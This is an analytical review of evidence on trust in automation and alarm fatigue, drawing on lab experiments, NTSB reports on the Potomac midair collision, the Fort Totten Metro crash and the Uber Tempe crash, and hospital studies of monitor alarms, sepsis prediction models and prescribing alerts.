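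Early experiments suggested that people distrust only the part of a system that fails. *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design* (Lopez, Watkins and Pak, 2022) describes studies by John Lee and Neville Moray in the 1990s, in which people ran a simulated pasteurization plant with three subsystems. One subsystem sometimes failed, and people could lose trust in it without losing trust in the other two.

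Later experiments mostly found that distrust of one automated aid spreads to others, an effect researchers call system-wide trust. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes experiments with two, four and eight gauges, each with its own aid. In every experiment, one unreliable aid reduced people's trust in the others. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) reports the same effect even when one aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect. False alarms from the unreliable aid spread more distrust than misses did, and they reduced both compliance with the perfect aids and reliance on them.

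Rice and colleagues also surveyed 94 people, asking about half of them to imagine a flight on which the oxygen masks dropped by mistake and the rest to imagine the same flight without the mistake. People who imagined the mistake had less trust in the masks and also in other devices, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. A second survey of 120 people found a similar effect when a rental car's low-fuel light came on although the tank was almost full. *Using System-wide Trust Theory to Analyze Passenger Loss of Trust*, which reports another survey about oxygen masks, found that trust in most of the unrelated devices fell nearly as much as trust in the masks. These surveys are weak evidence about operators, because passengers know little about the equipment, don't run it, and face no consequences for saying they distrust it.

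People's reported trust in automation doesn't always match how they use it. Lopez and colleagues had 82 students adjust the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. After a period in which everything worked, the automation for one room became only 60% reliable. When a single assistant controlled all the rooms, students' trust changed for every room. When each room had its own assistant with a different name and voice, trust fell only for the faulty one. But both groups reduced their use of the automation only in the faulty room.

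Experience may also limit the spread of distrust. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* reports that one unreliable drone did not significantly reduce experienced fighter pilots' trust when they supervised four drones in a simulator. But Jackson's (2026) master's thesis, *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment*, reports that an unreliable drone reduced both trust in a perfectly reliable one and use of it. Participants in the thesis experiment monitored two drones while managing a collision-avoidance aid.

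All of these experiments involved devices that worked side by side, whereas an alarm supervises another system. This difference could reverse the effect. Each time a pipeline controller checks a leak alarm and finds the pipe intact, the controller has more reason to distrust the alarm, but also more reason to think that the pipe doesn't leak. False alarms might therefore increase trust in the main system while reducing trust in its alarm, which would make the operator less watchful. This is speculation, and false alarms also force operators to look at the system from time to time, which could help them notice other problems.

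None of the experiments described here combined a main system that rarely fails with an alarm that is usually false, though some came close in one respect. In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70% to 95% reliable, but these were also separate devices. Dixon and colleagues studied an alarm that monitored another system, but that system failed in half of the trials.

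A direct test would have four groups, one for each combination of a main system that fails often or rarely and an alarm that is usually true or usually false. Each session would need to end with a failure that is comparable across groups. For some participants, the alarm should stay silent during that failure, because only a silent failure shows how well people notice problems unaided.

If the four groups caught failures at the rates in the first table, the experiment would need about 60 people per group, with one failure per person, to have an 80% chance of detecting the extra loss from combining doubt with weak monitoring. The participants who experienced a silent failure would have to be added to that number, and a smaller effect would require a much larger experiment.

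## Ignored, silenced and suppressed alarms in transport accidents

Unlike the experiments, transport accidents involve systems that rarely failed and had alarms that people seldom needed to act on. However, investigators work backward from the disaster. They can usually establish when an alarm sounded and what people did next, but they have to infer why someone responded weakly or not at all.

Unwanted alarms can stop protecting people in several ways. In 2025 an air traffic controller near Washington responded to a conflict between two aircraft by asking a question when he should have given an order. Before a collision in 2009, the Washington Metro treated thousands of alarms a week as insignificant. Engineers at Uber, worried about false alarms, built a delay into a self-driving test car that later killed a pedestrian.

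### A conflict alert over the Potomac

On the night of January 29, 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided over the Potomac River, about half a mile from Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. In *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the National Transportation Safety Board put much of the blame on the FAA, whose route design let helicopters fly directly beneath an approach path for airliners. The FAA also had data showing repeated close encounters near the airport and had not acted on them in time. The alert in the control tower was therefore a late defense against a collision risk that these faults had already raised.

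One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters. About two minutes before the collision, he pointed out the jet to the helicopter crew. The instructor pilot replied almost at once that he had it in sight and asked for visual separation, under which a pilot who can see another aircraft takes responsibility for avoiding it. The controller agreed. Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the board had concluded the instructor probably identified the wrong aircraft. Five airplanes were approaching in the dark, and each looked like only a point of light from the helicopter.

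| Time before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| About 26 seconds | The conflict alert begins in the tower |
| About 20 seconds | The controller asks the helicopter crew if they have the jet in sight |
| 19 seconds | The jet's own collision-warning system announces traffic |
| 17 seconds | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but the crew doesn't receive the instruction |
| 6 seconds | The instructor asks the pilot flying the helicopter to move left |
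| 1 second | The jet's crew sees the helicopter |

The conflict alert consists of a sound, a flashing "CA" on the radar display and a list of the aircraft involved. When it began, the controller was finishing an exchange with a medical helicopter about 16 miles to the west. He asked his question about six seconds later. Under FAA procedures, he should have warned both crews where the other aircraft was and, if possible, told them which way to turn, climb or descend. The board concluded that such a warning to either crew could have averted the collision. His question did not help the helicopter crew find the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds just as he told them to pass behind it.

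Two other people in the tower might have helped. The assistant controller, whose main duties included watching for conflicts, was writing down what the helicopters were doing when she heard the alert. The supervisor, who was listening to the radio on a loudspeaker and looking out of the window, saw the collision but did not recall the alert. The board thought he was probably less alert than usual after more than four hours of work, and also used the word "complacency." His failure to recall the alert is weak evidence that he had learned to ignore such sounds, because someone who has just watched a collision may remember little of the half-minute before it.

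Staff in that tower told investigators that they heard conflict alerts "often." An alert was audible behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the previous 30 minutes, though a single long alert could account for several of these. Controllers said that alerts often sounded for aircraft on diverging paths, or continued after they had dealt with the conflict. In Wilson (2026), *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, a presentation to the board, the investigator responsible for the controllers' performance summed this up as "desensitization a concern."

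The investigators established that alerts were common and that the controller's response was inadequate, but not that the frequent alerts caused the inadequate response. In a study the board cites, expert tower controllers' average times to detect abnormal events ranged from 14 to 204 seconds, so six seconds isn't especially slow. The controller also recalled noticing the conflict during his own scan, so the alert may not have prompted his response.

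The controller's words are harder to excuse than his delay, but workload explains them at least as well as desensitization does. He had felt "a little overwhelmed" 10 to 15 minutes earlier, when he was handling 10 aircraft. By 90 seconds before the collision he had 12, and he and the pilots made 29 radio transmissions in the last two minutes. The board noted that asking a question takes less mental effort than composing a full safety alert.

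The controller also had a reason to think the situation was under control, because the helicopter's instructor had said he could see the jet. The controller's question was in effect a check of the alarm, but it could hardly have produced any other answer, since a pilot who had mistaken another airplane for the jet would also have said yes. Unlike the conclusive check in the chemical-plant experiments, this one gave the controller almost no information. The 2009 study of conflict alerts found no cry-wolf effect among controllers who could judge most conflicts on their screens. It is a poor guide to this accident, perhaps because a radar display can show that two aircraft are converging but not whether one pilot has seen the other aircraft.

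Relying on visual separation had also become a habit. Controllers at the airport used it as their main way of keeping helicopters and airplanes apart, and it had nearly always worked. An Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered a traffic advisory before seeing the traffic, if he knew it was far away. So the controller's overreliance may have been on an arrangement between people, not on a machine.

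Visual separation probably also made alerts more common. Controllers at the airport otherwise had to keep helicopters and airplanes 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically, but no minimum applies under visual separation. Aircraft that pass close together under it could set off alerts that are nuisances but not false. The board cites a 2007 analysis of 607 conflict alerts, in which Allendoerfer and colleagues estimated that 81% to 87% of such alerts are nuisances. The 2008 estimates by Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai were much lower, which suggests that the estimates depend heavily on how a nuisance is defined.

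The jet's crew also had a warning, but it failed for a different reason, and even a crew that trusted it completely might not have avoided the collision. Their collision-warning system announced traffic 19 seconds before impact, but the airline instructed pilots to look for the other aircraft and not to maneuver on that warning alone. The system can also give a stronger warning that tells pilots how to maneuver, but not at such a low altitude. Many of the airline's pilots did not know the height at which it cut out. Both pilots were busy lining up with the runway, and for nine seconds after the warning the helicopter's lights probably could not be distinguished from the city lights behind them.

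The board recommended that the FAA make the conflict alert vary with the severity of the conflict, and then train controllers to use it. Three algorithms can set off the alert, depending on where the aircraft are or seem to be heading, but it looks and sounds the same each time. An FAA manager testified that software improvements are available to give each algorithm its own color or sound. That would help, although knowing which algorithm set off an alert isn't quite the same as knowing how serious the conflict is.

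It is unclear how the FAA has responded to these two proposals. Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB*, a story for the aviation site AVweb, that the board considered 11 of the FAA's 33 responses to its recommendations unacceptable. He identified only one of the 11, which concerns a rule that would require more aircraft to carry equipment that receives other aircraft's positions. Simulations suggested that such equipment could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before, roughly twice as much notice as the tower had.

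### Eight thousand alarms a week at Fort Totten

The Washington Metro's train control system keeps trains apart by dividing the track into about 3,000 circuits. Each circuit sends an electrical signal through the rails, and a train's wheels divert the signal, so the system treats a section with no signal as occupied. The design is meant to be fail-safe. A broken circuit should show a train that isn't there, which causes delays but no collisions.

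On June 17, 2009, technicians replaced a component of a train-detection circuit near Fort Totten station in Washington and turned up the circuit's power. According to the NTSB's *Collision of Two Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Metrorail Trains* (2010), a stray signal in the equipment then began to imitate the signal for an empty track, and for five days the circuit missed almost every train. Most trains were moving fast enough to roll on to the next circuit, which detected them again. On June 22, a train that had slowed behind another stopped entirely inside the faulty circuit. The control system registered the track as empty and commanded the next train to travel at 55 mph. The collision killed nine people, including the operator of the second train.

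Software in the control center checked for faulty circuits and raised two types of alarm. One type appeared when a circuit showed a train where there seemed to be none, and controllers' screens displayed about 5,000 of these a week. The other type, displayed about 3,000 times a week, appeared when a circuit showed empty track where there seemed to be a train, which is the dangerous fault. Together they averaged one alarm every 76 seconds, spread over the control center's consoles.

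Because so many alarms came from circuits that flickered between "occupied" and "vacant," Metro managers had classed both types as minor. If a controller did not acknowledge a minor alarm within 60 seconds, the computer acknowledged and deleted it. The software also created more than 1,000 phantom trains a week. To remove them, it deleted any train whose circuits had all shown empty track for 30 seconds, without giving an alarm. That rule would also delete a real train if the circuits beneath it stopped detecting it.

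The NTSB wrote that the number of alarms "would have thoroughly desensitized" the controllers. A newspaper story by Tyson (2010) quoted one of its investigators, Ruben Payan, as saying that the alarms "were being ignored because of the large amount that were being reported." But nobody measured the controllers' attention, and they may have ignored the alarms without being desensitized. The board could not establish that controllers were supposed to do anything about these alarms, so a controller could have ignored them and still followed the system's design, whatever he or she thought of their accuracy.

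The board concluded that the controllers could not have been expected to know that a collision was coming. Their screens showed traffic flow, but the information was too incomplete and too slow for last-minute warnings. Even a perfectly attentive controller would probably have made no difference in the final minute. The alarms could have been more useful in the five days before the collision, to whoever decided which circuits to repair first.

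For that purpose, many of the alarms weren't false, because a flickering circuit is faulty even when no train is in danger. The board found that about 100 circuits, some 3% of the total, produced more than half of the alarms. Repairing those circuits would have made the remaining alarms easier to take seriously. Minor failures at the Metro were so common that they hid a serious one, whereas in the earlier arithmetic most alarms are false because failures are rare.

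Maintenance crews had also seen signs of trouble. The crew that replaced the component noticed the circuit flickering and reported it, and the maintenance desk opened a work order. A second crew saw the same thing the next day but did not report it, partly because the circuit had passed a test. The test imitated a train with a metal connection across the rails, but not in the middle of the circuit, where it would have revealed the fault. Metro engineers had specified a better test after two near-collisions close to Rosslyn station in 2005, but none of the technicians investigators interviewed knew about it. The engineers had also written a program to search past data for undetected trains, but it was no longer used.

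The operator of the second train was running it in automatic mode, as the rules required. Citing the 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, the board suggested that she had probably come to trust the automated train control system. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the collision, because she applied the emergency brake, and by the time she could see that the train ahead had stopped, it was too late for anyone to avoid hitting it.

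The board thought that managers tolerated faults in the control system partly because it had performed well in the past, and that this may explain why they required no response to the alarms. If so, Fort Totten closely matches the process described in earlier sections, except that it happened in an organization instead of in one person. Managers who believed the system was fail-safe had little reason to investigate its alarms, and the number of harmless alarms gave them another reason not to. The board had good evidence for the policy on alarms and the low priority of repairs, but it inferred the managers' reasons.

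A manager who dismissed each of these circuit failures as harmless would have been right nearly every time. The circuit near Rosslyn had failed to detect trains from time to time since at least 1988, when the surviving records begin, 17 years before the near-collisions there. Even the Fort Totten circuit, which missed almost every train, caused a collision only when one train happened to stop within its boundaries.

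### A one-second delay in Tempe

On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself while an operator supervised from behind the wheel. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors had detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. But the software kept reclassifying her, from a vehicle to an unknown object to a bicycle. Each time, it discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

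The software registered an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car not to brake or swerve hard for the first second of an emergency, a feature they called action suppression. During that second the system would check whether the hazard was real and look for a way around it, or the operator would take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the delay because it was worried that false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently.

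The worry was reasonable, because a car that brakes hard for imaginary obstacles will get hit from behind more often. In the previous year and a half, other vehicles had run into the back of Uber's self-driving cars 25 times, though the board did not say that sudden braking had caused any of those crashes.

The choices that went with the delay are much harder to defend. The system did not alert the operator when action suppression began. If the emergency was still there a second later, the car would brake firmly only if that could prevent a collision altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake firmly to reduce the severity of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

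When the emergency began, the car was traveling at about 43 mph, some 22 meters from the point of impact. By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, braking at the system's limit of 7 meters per second squared from that moment would have cut the impact speed to about 17 mph. Uber also limited how abruptly the braking could build up, and with that limit the car would still have been going roughly 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have helped only modestly. Harder braking would have helped much more, but it also makes false alarms dangerous.

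An earlier alert might not have helped much either. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted the operator that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. The situation was different, but three seconds is more than twice the time available once the software registered the emergency. To give her three seconds, the system would have had to alert her before it predicted a collision, and with such a lenient threshold it would probably have sounded alerts for many harmless objects.

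Uber's design therefore relied on the operator already watching the road. But video showed that she looked down toward the bottom of the center console for 34% of the time the car was moving, and records showed that her phone was streaming a television show. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up again about one second before it. The board found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact.

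The board gave the operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash and called it "a typical effect of automation complacency." The distraction is well established, but its link to automation is an inference from research on other people, because the investigators had no comparable video of her driving an ordinary car. The circumstances do fit that inference, since she had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode and Uber's cars had traveled it about 50,000 times. The company had also reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one and rarely reviewed the video that would have shown what they were doing.

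Her first lap that evening shows how little feedback she had. About 23 minutes before the crash, on the same section of road, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. That was several times as long as the glance that preceded the crash, and nothing happened.

In this case the operator had no frequent alarms to distrust. The engineers had dealt with false alarms in advance by withholding the car's response, and they relied on her to make up for it, while she seems to have relied on the car. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep a record of an object's movements when its classification changed, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it couldn't prevent a collision. Uber also put a second operator back in each car and began monitoring operators' attention in real time.

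The Volvo's factory-fitted warning and emergency braking were also off, because Uber and Volvo believed that the factory radar and Uber's would interfere with each other and that the brakes could not handle commands from both systems. False alarms were not the reason. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed perfect sensors, the factory system would have avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

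Crews sometimes disable alarms themselves. The fishing vessel Louisa sank at anchor in Scotland's Outer Hebrides in April 2016, and three of the four people on board died. The crew had reportedly disabled an alarm that should have warned them of flooding, though this alone doesn't establish that they had grown tired of needless alarms.

### The ignored alarms that nobody investigates

Investigators rarely examine alarms that someone ignored without consequences or handled well, so cases like these don't show that ignoring alarms is usually disastrous.

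Reading accident reports one at a time can mislead, as an invented example shows. Suppose that two airports each have 1,000 alerts a year for real conflicts, and that one conflict in 100 would end in a collision if the controller did nothing. Controllers ignore 1% of these alerts at the first airport and 50% at the second. If responding always prevents a collision, the first airport can expect one collision every ten years and the second can expect five a year. Yet every accident report from either airport will describe an ignored alert, so no single report would reveal which airport had the problem.

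Allendoerfer and colleagues started their analysis from alerts instead of accidents. In terminal control, controllers did not respond to 44% of the alerts, and none of those cases led to an operational error. When controllers did act, they had most often done so before the alert began. An investigator who knew only that a controller had not responded to an alert could easily mistake good anticipation for neglect.

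Even if controllers had ignored all 607 alerts in that analysis without a single error, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1 in 200, by the rule of three mentioned earlier. A busy airport could reach 200 alerts quickly. Studies of this size therefore can't show that it is safe to leave alerts unanswered, even when they show that most unanswered alerts are harmless.

Using these accidents to support the theory is also somewhat circular. The NTSB relied on laboratory research to explain why the Metro operator would have trusted her train, and it called the Uber operator's distraction a typical effect of complacency. An accident that investigators interpreted using the research can't serve as independent evidence that the research applies outside the laboratory.

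Recordings from ordinary operations would be a better test. Researchers could compare how controllers respond to alerts for real conflicts at towers where alerts are common and at towers where they are rare, accounting for traffic and the use of visual separation. The 2009 study did something similar for en route control, but towers may be different. If the FAA changes the conflict alert as the board proposed, recordings from before and after the change would show whether controllers respond faster or more forcefully to the most serious conflicts.

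## Alarms and predictive alerts in hospitals

Hospitals offer the best field evidence on how people treat alarms that rarely matter. Their monitors log every alarm, including those that people ignore without harm, and researchers have filmed nurses to time their responses. Hospitals are a weaker test of overreliance as a whole, because a monitor doesn't control a patient's body the way an autopilot controls an aircraft, and some patients are so ill that emergencies aren't rare.

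### Two and a half million alarms in a month

Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every monitor alarm in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013 (*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. A nurse with two patients would hear about 187 in a 12-hour shift, and spending one minute on each would take just over three hours.

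Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 audible alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8% of them false. The share ranged from 32% for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart quivers instead of pumping, to 97% for one kind of slow heartbeat. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the monitor's traces, accounted for 5,725 of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

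Rarity was only one of the causes. Brushing one's teeth can produce a signal that looks like a lethal rhythm on six of the monitor's seven traces, and the seventh, which shows a normal heartbeat, was often not on the screen. Alarm settings were another cause. One patient's heart rate hovered between 130 and 135, but nobody changed the alarm limit of 130. This and repeated alerts for a rhythm disorder the staff already knew about helped produce an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

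Many true alarms required no action. Of the monitors' 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm, 502 were true. Of these, 334 came from one patient with an implanted device that ended each episode. Only 12 of the rest were for episodes that reached 30 seconds, when guidelines recommend treatment. A nurse who ignored all the tachycardia alarms would have been wrong about once in 320 alarms, but those 12 alarms signaled life-threatening events in six patients, five of whom died.

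### How long nurses take to respond

For *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time* (2015), Bonafide, Lin and colleagues filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital for 210 hours, with half of the sessions in intensive care and half on a general ward. They called an alarm actionable if it led to treatment or a bedside consultation, or should have. Of the alarms about patients' conditions, 12.9% were actionable in intensive care and 1.0% on the ward.

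The researchers then timed how long nurses took to come in or look through a door or window after a potentially critical alarm sounded with no clinician in the room. They compared this time with the number of nonactionable alarms the same patient had had in the previous two hours.

| Unit and recent nonactionable alarms | Alarms timed | Half answered within | 90% answered within |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
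| Intensive care, 0–29 | 70 | 1.6 min | 18.6 min |
| Intensive care, 30–79 | 122 | 6.3 min | 22.5 min |
| Intensive care, 80 or more | 27 | 16.0 min | 32.0 min |
| Ward, 0–29 | 159 | 9.8 min | 25.0 min |
| Ward, 30–79 | 211 | 11.6 min | 44.6 min |
| Ward, 80 or more | 58 | 8.3 min | 63.8 min |

In intensive care, nurses' response times rose across the whole range when a patient had had many needless alarms. On the ward, the typical response time hardly changed, but the slowest responses became much slower. The ward pattern looks more like nurses deciding that certain alarms could wait than like a general loss of attention.

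The nurses may have been right, because a restless baby with a loose sensor sets off a lot of alarms, and a nurse who has just left the room knows the baby is fine. Nurses may also have been busier when alarms were frequent. Bonafide and colleagues had too few nurses and patients to adjust for workload or severity of illness, and they presented alarm fatigue only as a possible explanation.

The effect disappeared in the team's larger study, which could make such adjustments. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, and that the number of recent nonactionable alarms was not associated with response time. Nurses responded faster when they had only one patient, when the patient had already needed help after an alarm, and when the alarm was for a lethal rhythm. They responded more slowly as their shift went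 on.

Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* quotes Bonafide as saying that the nurses' "intuition was correct" about which alarms would be important. Two nursing researchers who wrote a commentary on the study called the response times "astonishing" for a leading children's hospital. These views are compatible, but with only 50 actionable alarms, some of which must have sounded with a nurse already in the room, there was little chance to catch the nurses' intuition being wrong.

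The larger study is fairly good evidence against the idea that two hours of mostly non-actionable alarms makes a nurse ignore the next one. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of years of such alarms. Fewer than 1 alarm in 200 was actionable, so the study had no comparison group of nurses whose alarms were mostly useful. The tornado surveys had the same problem. Nurses' slower responses later in a shift could come from tiredness or from the alarms accumulated that day.

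*Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) also found that nurses relied on clinical and contextual details to decide how to respond, and thought intervention was necessary in only 7% of the responses observed. Alarms often stop if nurses wait. In a Kenyan newborn unit, 87% of 565,413 alarms stopped within 30 seconds, according to *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026).

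Some factors that seem to affect how nurses respond to alarms may do so only in certain hospitals or units. In a Philadelphia study, nurses responded faster when the family was away, perhaps because a parent at the bedside would call for help. But in a newborn intensive care unit with private rooms, many nurses said they responded faster with parents present. The second study, *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, also found that nurses were already in the room for 35% of critical alarms. The nurses' own care had probably set off many of these, so a raw count of alarms exaggerates how often a nurse needs to come from outside the room.

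Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, studied 396,011 alarms from three Swedish emergency departments. About 86% were technical alarms, caused by problems such as a loose sensor. Staff confirmed the most severe clinical alarms in a median of 11 seconds and less severe ones in a median of 132 seconds. These times aren't comparable with the Philadelphia times, which cover only alarms in rooms without staff.

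More alarms did slow the Swedish staff, but mainly in confirming the less severe ones. The median confirmation time rose by one second for every 128 extra alarms an hour if the alarm was severe, and for every 4.8 if it was less severe. Technical alarms alone varied between about 100 and 350 an hour over the day. If the relationship is linear, an increase of that size would add about two seconds for severe alarms and 52 seconds for the others. The researchers couldn't tell which alarms were true, and pressing a button to confirm an alarm isn't the same as examining the patient.

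In interviews, a nurse at one of these departments mentioned "the boy who cried wolf" unprompted. A physician described a different problem, which can arise even when staff trust the alarm. When the nurse is away, the assistant nurse and the physician may each assume that a beeping monitor is someone else's job.

### Alerts that predict illness

Most monitor alarms go off when a measurement crosses a limit, and a nurse can often check one by looking at the patient. A predictive alert is harder to check. It comes from a model that combines many pieces of information to estimate whether a patient will become ill. An accurate alert is most useful when the patient still looks well, but a patient may also look well when the alert is false, so looking at the patient may not show whether the alert is right. Even afterward, a doctor who gave antibiotics may not know whether the patient would have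 become ill without them.

The best-studied example predicts sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection that damages the organs. Epic, which sells medical-records software to hospitals, released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018 and a second in 2022. Both give each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. The second version's inputs include age, diagnoses, test results, vital signs, nurses' assessments and medication. A score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

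In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the first version of Epic's sepsis model on about 38,000 hospital stays. The model did much worse than Epic had reported. The usual measure of such models is the probability that a random patient with the illness scores higher than a random patient without it, so 50% is no better than guessing. Epic's figure was 76% to 83%, but the researchers found 63%, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model flagged nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those flagged had sepsis. It also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

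Epic objected to the researchers' low alert threshold. In a statement quoted in Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that this threshold would suit a rapid response team that "wants to cast a wide net," and that a higher one would suit attending physicians and nurses. The advice is sound, but a higher threshold would have missed even more cases.

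The second version is clearly better, though the people who receive its alerts might not notice. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran it silently at the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts, without showing clinicians the scores. Here are their results at the threshold that best balanced hits and false alarms, next to the 2021 results:

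| | Version 1, Michigan | Version 2, Massachusetts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hospital visits with sepsis | 7% | 2.9% |
| Visits flagged | 18% | about 21% |
| Sepsis cases flagged | 33% | 82% |
| Flagged visits that were sepsis | 12% | 11% |

The second model caught far more of the cases, yet about eight in nine of the patients it flagged didn't have sepsis. A nurse who judged the two models only by their alerts would think they were equally bad. The comparison is rough, because the studies defined sepsis differently and the Massachusetts one included people whom the emergency department sent home. The definition alone makes a big difference, since only 6.8% of the flagged visits in Massachusetts counted as sepsis under the one that Medicare uses to measure hospital quality.

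A hospital can also use an improved model to reduce false alerts. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the first and second versions of a sepsis model on 227,091 visits at four US health systems, with thresholds set so that each version caught 60% of cases. Between 13% and 26% of the patients flagged by the second version had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% for the first.

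Those figures are shares of patients. The model scores each patient repeatedly, so one patient can set off many alerts, and staff had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts for each one that was followed by sepsis within 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number but would not make the remaining alerts much more believable.

The 60% also leaves out some of the sickest patients. The model's second version isn't reliable in the first hour without a blood count, so Wong and colleagues excluded patients who developed sepsis before then. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan, so the model flagged only about 42% of all the hospital's sepsis patients in time.

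Timing was a worse problem for the first version. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders tests and antibiotics, and a model that uses those orders may only repeat the doctor's suspicion. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a study of 77,000 patients in which the first version ranked patients correctly 87% of the time when all scores from their stay were counted. This fell to 53% when only scores from before anyone had ordered a blood culture were counted. Such an alert may seem trustworthy because it tends to agree with the doctor, but it gives the doctor almost no new information.

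The second version seems less dependent on doctors' suspicions, although the evidence conflicts. Wong and colleagues found that its accuracy fell by one to three percentage points when they counted only scores from before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis. Dutta and colleagues found a drop from 89% to 75% when they counted only scores from before the first order for lactic acid, a blood test doctors use when they suspect sepsis.

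The silent test in Massachusetts has a clear advantage because its alerts couldn't influence what doctors ordered. Both studies counted a patient as septic partly because doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics, so an alert that prompts those orders can count as true because of its own effect. Wong and colleagues argue that this probably didn't distort their results much, since sepsis rates stayed the same after the new model was introduced.

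### When doctors override alerts

Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, drug interactions and unsuitable doses, and doctors dismiss most of these warnings. A high override rate doesn't show whether the doctors were wrong to dismiss the warnings, though people often cite it as proof of alarm fatigue.

In a 2018 study, Adrian Wong and colleagues in Boston reviewed 2,448 overridden medication alerts in intensive care and judged 82% of the overrides appropriate. Actual or potential drug injuries followed 16.5% of the inappropriate overrides and 2.7% of the appropriate ones, a roughly sixfold difference that suggests the reviewers' distinction was real. But because appropriate overrides were so much more common, they still preceded about 55 of the roughly 129 injuries. Complying with those alerts might have prevented some of these injuries, but it would also have meant withholding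 drugs that clinicians had good reason to order in nearly 2,000 other cases.

Making alerts hard to override can also hurt patients, because doctors need to be able to override false ones. In a randomized trial published in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues compared a nearly unavoidable block with an ordinary warning when doctors ordered the blood thinner warfarin together with a common antibiotic. Doctors dropped the order in 57% of cases with the block, compared with 13.5% with the warning. But the block delayed treatment that four patients needed, and the researchers ended the trial early.

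### Cutting alarms, or sending them to someone else

If false alarms slow people down, reducing them should lead to faster responses. Hospital studies that reduced false alarms have mostly measured the number of alarms or nurses' opinions, rather than response times.

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* reports on an intensive care unit that adjusted several alarm limits, turned off alarms for minor irregularities and trained its nurses. Alarms fell by 24%, from 64,500 to 49,319, but the study concluded that this was not enough to reduce alarm fatigue. Nurses who still hear tens of thousands of alarms may not notice the reduction.

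Software that identifies which of a patient's alarm limits need changing had a somewhat better result. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* found fewer and shorter alarms for heart rate, breathing and blood pressure, though not for blood oxygen. Afterward, fewer nurses said they had seen someone ignore an important alarm. That is encouraging, but the nurses were relying on memory and knew about the new software.

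*Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, a before-and-after study of training for intensive care nurses, comes closest to measuring how staff respond to alarms. The share of alarms that were false fell from 79.5% to 48.9%, so the share that were true grew to about two and a half times its earlier level. Effective responses, in which a nurse checked the alarm and dealt with the cause or told a doctor, rose by only eight percentage points, from 38.9% to 46.9%. Distrust of false alarms therefore can't have been the only reason for poor responses. The training also taught nurses how to respond, so even that increase may have little to do with the drop in false alarms.

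None of these three studies shows that patients did better. In 2021, F. Perry Wilson and colleagues at Yale tested what would happen if a hospital removed an alert entirely. In a trial covering 6,030 patients, they gave some doctors pop-up alerts about acute kidney injury and withheld them from others. The results suggest that doctors could have done without the alert. Within 14 days, 21.3% of patients in the alert group had died, needed dialysis or developed worse kidney injury, compared with 20.9% of the others. At the two nonteaching hospitals, more patients died in the alert group, and the researchers couldn't establish why.

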